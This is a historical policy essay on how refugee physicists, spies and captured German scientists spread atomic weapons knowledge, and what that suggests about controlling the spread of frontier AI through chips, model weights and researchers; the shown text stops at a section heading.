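# What the Movement of Weapons Scientists Implies for Controlling the Spread of Frontier AI

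## How weapons knowledge moves between states

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. For atomic weapons, it has mostly meant guarding fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that every atomic bomb needs), the plants that produce it and the specialized machines inside those plants. But people also carry capability. Refugee physicists worked on the first atomic bombs, German rocket engineers worked on missiles for their former enemies, and several later programs began with students returning from foreign laboratories. Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They already restrict exports of advanced chips. Whether they should also worry about where researchers go, and what an employee could carry out of the building, depends partly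 on how much the movement of people mattered to the spread of weapons.

It is hard to find out how much weapons knowledge a state gains when a scientist moves there. A country can take in a famous scientist and test a bomb ten years later, yet the scientist may have contributed very little if the main obstacle was the lack of a uranium plant. So for each case it helps to ask what the person could bring and what else the receiving state lacked.

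### The channels

Scientists who emigrate permanently bring their skill, judgment and professional contacts, and have years to teach others. Paid recruits bring the same sort of expertise, but usually for a limited time and for a problem the buyer already knows it has. In a forced transfer, the victors of a war take specialists home with them. It is easier to make these captives work than to make them speak candidly, and their captors have good reason to keep them away from the center of a secret program. Espionage mostly moves documents, which a spy who is also an expert can explain, but only in short and risky meetings.

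Training abroad may be the most important channel for atomic weapons knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that states that built a bomb, or came close, staffed their programs almost entirely with their own nationals. In the early years, they sent some of those nationals to foreign nuclear laboratories and then brought them back. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what South Africans learned abroad concerned peaceful nuclear technology, but it was also useful for weapons.

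The first bomb program is an exception to Carrigan's pattern because it relied heavily on refugees. The pattern also concerns bombs and may not hold for missiles.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on in documents, drawings or files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people learn by doing and pass on mainly by working alongside someone who lacks it. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, because most people who can ride one could not write instructions that would enable a beginner to do it.

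Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes the early spread of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but laboratories elsewhere often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had worked on a cyclotron before. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate for this reason.

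The line between the two kinds of knowledge is less clear than the definitions suggest. Carrigan illustrates tacit knowledge with Iran's gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They kept destroying themselves because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. Engineers lost a number of machines, and probably weeks of work, before they found the cause. Yet the instruction to wear gloves is easy to write down, and the Iranians just hadn't been told. Much of what people call tacit knowledge is probably like this, and an experienced visitor could pass it on in an afternoon.

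A technique can also come to require less tacit knowledge over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first it worked only for technicians with "golden hands," but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Language models may reduce the need for tacit knowledge further. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers used such models to infer unstated know-how from experts' behavior and pass it on to novices. If this worked widely, it would matter for proliferation, because experts' time normally limits the spread of tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) makes this point about the economy in general.

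### The argument that copying a bomb means reinventing it

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied this distinction to atomic weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, and that tacit knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die. After a gap of perhaps two generations, they argued, a state that wanted the bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again. This challenged the conventional view that nobody could uninvent the bomb because the physics was in the textbooks.

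MacKenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By then designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace judgment. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosive yield came within 25 percent of it. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and given up. A newcomer with a strong physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Interviewees' estimates of the number of experienced designers in the whole country in the late 1980s ranged from fifty to seventy.

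These people had something to gain from saying so, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1990s and could argue that designers' judgment decays without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw this problem and answered that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. So did the computing specialists, who might have liked to claim that their programs were enough. This is a fair reply to the concern about motives, but it doesn't address another weakness they admit. Most of the designers had spent their careers on highly refined weapons with small margins for error, and a first bomb can be much cruder.

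The historical record avoids that objection because it concerns each state's first bomb. If explicit knowledge were enough, later programs should have been faster than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates show that later programs were slower.

| Country | Program began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
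|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, and Britain had people who had helped design it, but neither country built a bomb faster than the United States had. China had Soviet advisers, but Chinese colleagues remembered the weapons designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak." According to American officials, Pakistan received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master part of it.

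The dates alone do not show how much of this delay was due to a lack of skill. Every country in the table had to produce its own fissile material, so a slow program may have been waiting for uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had already been available. Budgets also differed enormously. Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and its bomb program had to compete with other government bodies for skilled staff. The starting dates are rough too, since the Soviet Union had already run a small project during the war.

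Later states also started out knowing that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not. This makes their slower times more surprising, because a government that knows the goal is reachable can commit money early and skip some dead ends. But it also weakens the claim about uninvention, since that knowledge would survive any gap in practice. The first overseas tests all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the view that little of the craft can spread without its practitioners.

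In one case, fissile material was not the obstacle. In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California. Its staff could draw on the national stock of material and, with the right clearance, on everything that Los Alamos, the original bomb laboratory, had written down. They mostly lacked experience, and relations with Los Alamos were too poor for easy collaboration. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The next, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The first success came in March 1955, about two and a half years after the laboratory opened. However, Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying existing designs, so some of the delay was due to that choice rather than to inexperience.

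The last column of the table, however, shows that three of the four later countries went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this to mean that tacit knowledge may matter most for a state's first atomic bomb, and less once the state has its own working weapons establishment.

The modest version of Mackenzie and Spinardi's thesis holds up better than the bold one. Dennis argues that a program without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but does not stop. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves acknowledged in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. More recent writing on disarmament looks beyond skill alone. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023)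 treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies and institutions, and the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling it.

### Absorptive capacity and the slowest input

A visitor's knowledge helps little if nobody can use it. A country's or company's ability to use outside knowledge, called its absorptive capacity, depends on trained people, working industries and institutions that can coordinate a large project. Before 1991, Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and a lot of imported equipment, but the international inspectors who dismantled its weapons program after the Gulf War found it short of skilled people. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete bomb-making system that a Pakistani supplier apparently promised the country.

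Even a state that can use the knowledge may not finish any sooner for having it. Suppose a program needs a workable design and enough fissile material, and pursues both at once. The design will be ready in year 4 and the material in year 6. The bomb then comes in year 6, because the finishing date is the later of the two:

finishing date = max(design date, material date) = max(4, 6) = 6

Suppose a spy delivers documents that cut the design work from four years to two. The bomb still comes in year 6, because the material does not arrive until then. If the state had managed to buy its material by year 3, the same documents would have brought the bomb forward from year 4, when the design would otherwise have been ready, to year 3. The spy's value therefore depends on whether the documents speed up the slowest input, which is the ingredient that arrives last and so sets the date of success.

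Fissile material has often been the slowest input to obtain for atomic bombs. Construction of the American plutonium reactors at Hanford employed 45,000 people at its peak, while Los Alamos needed several thousand staff. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan criticizes political scientists for judging how close a country is to a bomb by its general industrial strength or research reactor experience rather than by the specific facilities that make fissile material.

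The rule is a simplification, and it can understate the value of a spy or an emigrant. Information about one input sometimes speeds up another. After 1945 the world knew that both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb had worked, so the Soviet Union could save time on material by concentrating on plutonium first instead of racing for both. The date a state gets the bomb also doesn't show how much the program cost. A spy who doesn't bring that date forward may still save the state money by sparing it many failed experiments.

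### What each kind of program needs

A bomb program needs fissile material, a design, and people who know physics, metals, explosives and electronics. It also needs money, a test site, and years of political backing. A missile program needs engines, propellants, guidance, precision factories, test ranges, and engineers who can make all of this work together. Nothing that goes into a missile is scarce in quite the way fissile material is, so experienced engineers are more likely to be the bottleneck in a missile program than in a bomb program.

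Building a frontier AI model takes compute, data and specialized labor. Compute is the computing power developers use to train, test and run models, and it comes from very large numbers of advanced chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A second stage refines the model and needs less compute but a lot of skilled work. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

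Training produces the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the work that produced it. Weapons history has no real equivalent. The Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after obtaining stolen drawings, whereas a thief with the weights has the finished product and can copy it.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that get the same capability from less compute. This is the part of AI that researchers carry in their heads, and it improves quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Researchers disagree about how important better methods are compared with more computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson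 (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to greater training compute. In their data, the compute behind the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, or roughly threefold a year. That rate is probably lower than Epoch AI's partly because Mertens and colleagues count each company's private techniques separately.

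By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high. If outsiders also overestimate compute for other companies' newest models, studies that rely on such estimates will understate the contribution of better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The rule that the slowest input sets the pace therefore applies to AI only loosely, because better methods can make up for some missing chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research labor and compute as inputs that each raise the value of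 the other.

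## Refugee physicists and the first atomic bombs

In April 1933, a few months after Hitler came to power, the German government ordered the removal of "non-Aryans" from the civil service. University staff were civil servants, so Jewish academics lost their posts almost at once. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Austrian universities dismissed theirs too. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, count about 2,400 academics among the roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés who had taken refuge in the United States by 1944. Many struggled to get American visas, and antisemitism made it hard to find university jobs once they arrived, according to the same researchers' summary for the Cato Institute.

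Rudolf Peierls, a German physicist, was already abroad on a fellowship and did not go back. He worked in Rome, Cambridge and Manchester before Mark Oliphant, an Australian, offered him a post at Birmingham. Otto Frisch, an Austrian who had lost his job in Hamburg, arrived there in 1939. Others went to the United States. Hans Bethe, whom the University of Tübingen dismissed in 1933, later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Berlin, helped bring the idea of a bomb to President Roosevelt in October 1939, through a letter that Albert Einstein signed. Roosevelt set up a committee, but Lee (2022) notes in *Crucial?* that the president took no action that would have let the scientists make fast progress.

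### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Physicists already knew that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. They also knew that uranium-235, the kind useful for a bomb, makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Most assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, which made building one seem impractical.

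Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, without putting numbers into it. Around February 1940, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235. They estimated that the critical mass was about a pound. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that this was far too low but that the analysis was sound. The amount needed was still measured in kilograms, so a bomb was now possible, though very expensive.

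*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) warned that an atomic bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. It still argued that Britain should start production quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, because no shelter would protect people from a German one and the best reply was the threat of a similar bomb.

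Frisch and Peierls contributed a question that others had failed to ask and a calculation good enough to make officials listen. They brought no secret out of Germany. As they pointed out, all the theoretical data were in print, and they feared that any rumor might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines." As enemy aliens they had little access to government, so Oliphant passed the paper on for them.

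### From the MAUD report to an American program

The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. It commissioned a year of research at four universities and the chemical company ICI. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a uranium bomb practicable. They estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million and that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Churchill approved the project, which made Britain the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb.

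The report had less effect in Washington at first. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, wondered whether the work should continue. In August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. He attended a meeting of the American uranium committee to make sure its members knew the British findings, and in September he presented the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

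American policy changed that autumn. A National Academy of Sciences committee that had copies of the MAUD reports reached similar conclusions in November, though it was less optimistic about cost and timing. Roosevelt then ordered an all-out program. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, credits the MAUD report with helping the American effort "turn the corner," because it offered specific plans from scientists whom Bush, Conant and the president respected.

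Nobody can say how much time this saved. Bush had asked for the Academy's review in April, before the MAUD Committee reported, and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December would have added urgency anyway. But the first test took place in July 1945 and Japan surrendered the next month, so a program that started even half a year later would probably have missed the war.

### What American industry built

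A year after the MAUD report, Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot separation plant. Fakley's *The British Mission* reports that by late 1943 the Americans expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. The MAUD Committee's figure of £5 million, about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate, was for one plant using one method. The Americans built plants for several methods at once and also made plutonium, which explains only part of the gap. Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, employed close to 75,000 people in the summer of 1945.

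The scientists had also underestimated how much work it would take to design a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer thought in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought a bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium, so he advised Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian émigré, not to join Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the laboratory's technical staff had grown to about 3,000 within three years.

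Britain had lost most of its bargaining power by the time its scientists joined this effort. In October 1941, when Britain was ahead in the science, Roosevelt had offered to coordinate the work or run it jointly. Churchill replied coolly two months later. By mid-1942 the Americans had overtaken the British and no longer needed a partner, and they soon restricted what they shared. Cooperation resumed only after the Quebec Agreement of August 1943.

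Nineteen members of the British Mission worked at Los Alamos. Lee names six of them as refugees: Frisch, Peierls, Egon Bretscher, George Placzek, Joseph Rotblat and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Six of the 19 headed research groups, and four of those six were refugees. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235 by experiment. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion who was not a refugee, was one of the most useful visitors. He supplied much of the physical intuition that the laboratory's theorists lacked when they began work on the plutonium bomb.

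General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, acknowledged a substantial British contribution but maintained that the United States could have managed without it. Lee agrees that the Americans would have beaten Germany to the bomb either way, though she thinks the Mission achieved far more than its size would suggest. Both judgments seem fair for the years after 1943 but less convincing for 1940 and 1941, when the memorandum and the MAUD report helped persuade two governments to begin work on a bomb.

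### Britain after the McMahon Act

In August 1946 the McMahon Act made it illegal for Americans to share nuclear information even with close allies, but British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos. For this reason, American officials considered Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), by British government historians. The years that followed therefore come close to an experiment in how much a small group of experienced people can achieve without their former laboratory, although a 1948 arrangement allowed Britain some technical information.

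The most valuable veteran was William Penney, a British mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos from June 1944, witnessed the bombing of Nagasaki and advised on the American tests of 1946. *First Waltz*, a history of the engineering of Britain's first bomb, credits him with the formal knowledge and tacit know-how to teach a new team. He had few former colleagues to help, because most had moved to other jobs. Fuchs, Bretscher and Ernest Titterton were at Harwell, the atomic energy research center.

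The veterans' knowledge also had gaps. The Americans had kept the Mission out of the groups that handled the preparation, chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium, the material Britain chose for its bomb. Penney's team meant to reproduce the Nagasaki weapon from partial knowledge, but they ended up redesigning much of it, including the explosive assembly, the casing and the electronics.

MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the British program as a case of reinvention rather than copying. But *First Waltz* attributes the changes in the design to local production needs and the engineers' urge to improve things, as well as to missing knowledge. The British bomb was better than the American bombs of 1946 in several respects, including efficiency and safety, so the team was not simply struggling to remember the American design.

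The dates suggest that plutonium was the main reason the test came so late. Britain began planning to produce it in 1945, but the government did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947, and Penney's organization started work that June. The first production reactor, at Windscale in northwest England, started up in October 1950. The test took place on October 3, 1952. The National Archives' *Operation Hurricane* records that it used Canadian as well as British plutonium, which suggests that Britain's own supply was still tight. Money was also short. The country's finances were desperate when ministers approved the program, at a meeting that excluded the main economic departments.

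If plutonium did arrive last, a better memory of the design would not have brought the test forward by much. The Los Alamos veterans could still have been essential, because without them the design might have taken longer than the plutonium. Fakley, a Ministry of Defence official, believed that the British program would have gone very differently without the wartime collaboration. He also said that when Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. So the McMahon Act made Britain duplicate a good deal of work, and perhaps delayed it somewhat, but did not prevent it from becoming a nuclear power.

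The United States also had trouble when staff left. It still had its documents and factories, but many of the people who knew how to use them had gone home. According to *First Waltz*, when David Lilienthal took over the American program in January 1947, he found one usable bomb and few people able to assemble the parts for more.

### What economists have measured

These cases involve a few unusual people, so it is hard to tell from them how much a typical loss of scientists matters. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) studied this question using university departments in Germany. Strong departments attract both good scientists and good buildings, so a simple comparison between departments would mislead. The paper instead used the Nazi dismissals, which removed scientists, and Allied bombing, which destroyed buildings, because both had little to do with a department's prospects.

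Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), while losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied how émigré chemists affected American invention, comparing US patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in America, so the researchers also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase. They attributed the gain mainly to new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields, rather than to higher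 productivity among Americans already there. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a digest of the paper, adds that patenting stayed high into the 1950s.

These numbers do not carry over to a bomb program. *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) reports that Moser chose chemistry partly because chemists patent their inventions, whereas physics research was often classified and so left no patents. The spillover in the patent study also depends on newcomers being free to enter a field, which secrecy is meant to prevent. The buildings Waldinger studied were mostly replaceable, whereas no country could buy a complex like Oak Ridge. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) points out that universities can readily buy generic laboratories and basic equipment on the market.

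### Did Germany lose the bomb with its physicists?

Waldinger's results make it very likely that the dismissals weakened German physics for decades. But many able scientists stayed, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, who had codiscovered fission in Berlin, so it doesn't follow that Hitler expelled the people who would have built him a bomb. In June 1939 Hahn's assistant Siegfried Flügge published a paper that discussed the explosive potential of nuclear energy, nine months before Frisch and Peierls wrote theirs.

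Historians have offered other explanations for the German project's failure. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Allied mission to investigate the project, blamed scientific blunders, complacency and Nazi interference in his book *Alsos* (1947). Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately held the project back. That is hard to reconcile with secret British recordings of interned German scientists in August 1945, in which Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

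Mark Walker's account in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) is more persuasive. In early 1942 German army officials concluded that nuclear weapons could not affect the outcome of the war and declined to attempt the huge industrial effort required. They had not simply misunderstood the physics, since a report for the army that February had estimated the material needed for a bomb at roughly the right order of magnitude.

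Britain had Frisch, Peierls and a favorable report that its prime minister had accepted, but it was short of labor and materials and could not build a pilot plant during the war. Germany would have faced similar shortages, as well as Allied bombing, even if it had kept every physicist it dismissed.

The dismissals may have mattered more for what the refugees did elsewhere. The refugees had reason to fear a German bomb, and that fear drove them to press the British and American governments to act. The scientists who remained in Germany had no comparable reason to press their own government, and they put up little resistance to the army's decision in 1942.

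## Spies and captured scientists in the Soviet atomic program

Some of the scientists who had stayed in Germany later worked toward an atomic bomb for the Soviet Union. In 1945 Soviet search teams took them east, together with their equipment and a large store of uranium. By then Moscow had been receiving secret papers from the British and American programs for almost four years, including some of the best from a physicist who had fled the Nazis.

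### The spies and what they passed on

The MAUD report, which persuaded Churchill to build a bomb, reached Moscow in October 1941. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British civil servant and one of the Cambridge Five, Soviet agents who had studied at Cambridge. But nobody in Moscow acted on the report, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the Cambridge spies' information seemed too good. Stalin did not order even a small atomic project until September 1942.

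Klaus Fuchs was probably the most valuable spy. He had been a Communist activist as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. Peierls hired him at Birmingham in 1941, and Fuchs contacted Soviet intelligence that year. He reached Los Alamos with the British Mission in 1944, and in June 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, volunteered to spy at 19. According to Soviet intelligence files, he feared that other countries could blackmail the Soviet Union if it didn't have the bomb. He provided a second, independent account of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied rough sketches and part of a component to a spy ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

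George Koval, an American, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and came back as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him, noticed his technical education and sent him to Oak Ridge, where he worked in radiation safety and could visit much of the site. The list of spies may still be incomplete, since historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

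John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate in *Spies* (2009) that Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, enough that they could cover machinery and factories as well as basic ideas. The spies' own skills mostly did not reach the Soviet program. Koval and Seborer both moved to the Soviet Union after the war, but Soviet officials did not trust them enough to make much use of their experience. Koval later taught chemistry in Moscow.

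Most of these people spied out of communist conviction. Fuchs later accepted some money, but he told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty. Money is a more likely motive for theft from AI companies, because the penalties are usually lighter and no foreign government today has the following that the Soviet Union had among educated people in the 1930s.

### How they got past security

In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told British police that Fuchs was a Communist, but MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave little weight to an accusation from a Nazi official. The ministry that oversaw atomic research knew about the allegation in 1941 and employed him anyway, because it needed theoretical physicists. Britain made him a citizen in 1942. When he joined the British Mission, Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its people and did not run his own check. The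 Americans were therefore relying on a judgment that British officials had made in a hurry for a much smaller project, and Fuchs's good work since then had made that judgment look sounder than it was.

The FBI and army intelligence split responsibility for catching spies in the United States, and they distrusted each other. Neither had been looking very hard for Soviet agents inside the project. Alex Wellerstein recounts in *Restricted Data* (2021) that Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. Groves had also worried that Congress might cut off the money if it learned how much he was spending.

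Stricter vetting would have harmed the Manhattan Project. Many of the best physicists had left-wing friends or pasts, including Oppenheimer. Groves considered him essential and cleared him over the objections of security officers. Fewer than one in a thousand project employees spied for the Soviet Union, so a rule that excluded everyone with communist connections would have removed many loyal people for each spy it stopped. Groves's more lenient approach let some spies through, but it was defensible in wartime, with Germany as the feared rival.

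Codebreaking exposed Fuchs. American analysts deciphered parts of some wartime Soviet cables, and in 1949 investigators matched the details about one agent to Fuchs's movements. They did not want to reveal in court that they could read the cables, so they needed a confession. An MI5 interrogator let Fuchs believe he might keep his job at Harwell, and he confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and he was never charged.

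### How Kurchatov used the intelligence

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, first saw the MAUD report in late 1942. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. In a letter to the official Mikhail Pervukhin, he wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation, 1995).

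His colleagues were already well prepared to use such guidelines. In 1941, without help from spies, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. They started from the same published paper by Peierls that lay behind the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish it. So Soviet physicists had come close to the central idea on their own, but they lacked a government willing to pay for the rest.

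Kurchatov could not tell other scientists where his information came from, at least at first, and he couldn't be sure it was right. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Khariton's team had to check everything in Fuchs's description themselves. Hall's separate account gave them some reassurance. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that Kurchatov also prepared the questions that Soviet intelligence put to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised Los Alamos.

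Michael Gordin suggests in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that this checking may have used up whatever time the intelligence saved, though he grants that the intelligence removed a lot of uncertainty. His first claim seems too skeptical, because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. The reduction in uncertainty was also valuable in itself. Beria had a list of leading scientists to arrest if the test failed, so the scientists had good reason to prefer a copy of a bomb that had worked to a better bomb of their own.

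Following the Americans also led the Soviet program away from centrifuges, which turned out to be the better technology for enriching uranium in the long run. Oleynikov (2000), a group leader at a Russian nuclear weapons center, writes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that Soviet researchers had experimented with centrifuges since 1940. After Kurchatov reviewed the American material in 1942, the program shifted its emphasis to gaseous diffusion, which the Americans later used on a large scale at Oak Ridge. The switch was probably right for a program in a hurry, because the early Soviet centrifuge weighed almost a ton and was far from practical.

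### The German specialists

In the spring of 1945 nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany to look for people, equipment and uranium. Several of the physicists wore the uniforms of secret police colonels. The only Soviet atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff at the time, so its own work must have almost stopped. On May 15, within a week of Germany's surrender, Beria ordered special German equipment sent to a Soviet laboratory, according to files described in The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2024). The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) reports that the Soviet Union recruited about 400 German scientists and technicians for atomic work.

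Some German scientists went willingly. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who ran a research laboratory at Siemens, thought he could not compete with American physicists and would be more appreciated in the Soviet Union. Manfred von Ardenne, who owned a well-equipped private laboratory in Berlin, signed an agreement to continue his research there. He flew to Moscow expecting to sign the papers for a new institute. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, about 100 soldiers arrived to pack up his laboratory.

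Nikolaus Riehl had less choice. He was the chief scientist of the Auer company, which had produced Germany's uranium metal, and he had moved west of Berlin hoping that British or American troops would find him. Two Soviet physicists found him first and invited him for a few days of discussions, which he recalled "lasted for 10 years."

Riehl brought the experience the Soviet program needed most urgently. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA history, explains that German scientists had learned during the war how to produce and cast uranium metal. The Soviet Union had made its first kilogram of the metal only in late 1944. Riehl's group of 14 Germans helped turn an old munitions factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, into a uranium plant, using equipment stripped from his company. By mid-1946 the plant was producing about a ton of pure metal a month.

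Riehl's group switched to a better purification method than the one it had used in Germany. Riehl learned of the method from a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, the official history of the Manhattan Project that the American government published in August 1945. Two of his colleagues had it ready for use by June 1946. The published description was brief, but it was enough for chemists who had spent years working with uranium.

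Von Ardenne and Hertz each led an institute near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, whose main task was to separate uranium-235. Hertz's group worked out how to control a diffusion plant and built an instrument for measuring its output. When the first plant opened in 1948 and produced nothing usable, officials brought in Hertz and two German colleagues for over a month to help diagnose the fault. This work did not contribute to the 1949 bomb, which used plutonium. The first Soviet test with enriched uranium came in 1951. Max Steenbeck's team at von Ardenne's institute, which included the Austrian prisoner of war Gernot Zippe, also developed a light centrifuge that proved important much later.

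Soviet managers kept the Germans away from the weapon itself. At a meeting in August 1945, Beria told von Ardenne to build the bomb. Von Ardenne realized he would never see Germany again if he did, and proposed that his institute work on enrichment instead. The officials agreed after half an hour's discussion, probably because they could never safely send home a captive who knew the design.

According to the CIA report, which drew on interviews with returned Germans, officials gave each German group an isolated part of the problem and often set up an all-Soviet team to work on the same part. The Soviet team could see the Germans' results, but the Germans seldom saw the Soviet team's. Guards escorted the Germans whenever they left their compounds. Before most of them went home in 1955, they spent about two and a half years on unclassified work so that their knowledge would go out of date.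 Coercion could be severe. In 1948 two scientists at another laboratory went on strike, possibly because their two-year contracts had run out, and one received 25 years in labor camps.

This arrangement wasted some effort, but it let the Soviet Union use foreign experts without trusting them and allowed Soviet scientists to concentrate on the most secret work. By working beside the Germans, many younger Soviet staff also learned skills they could not have learned from the stolen documents.

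### Uranium and the date of the first test

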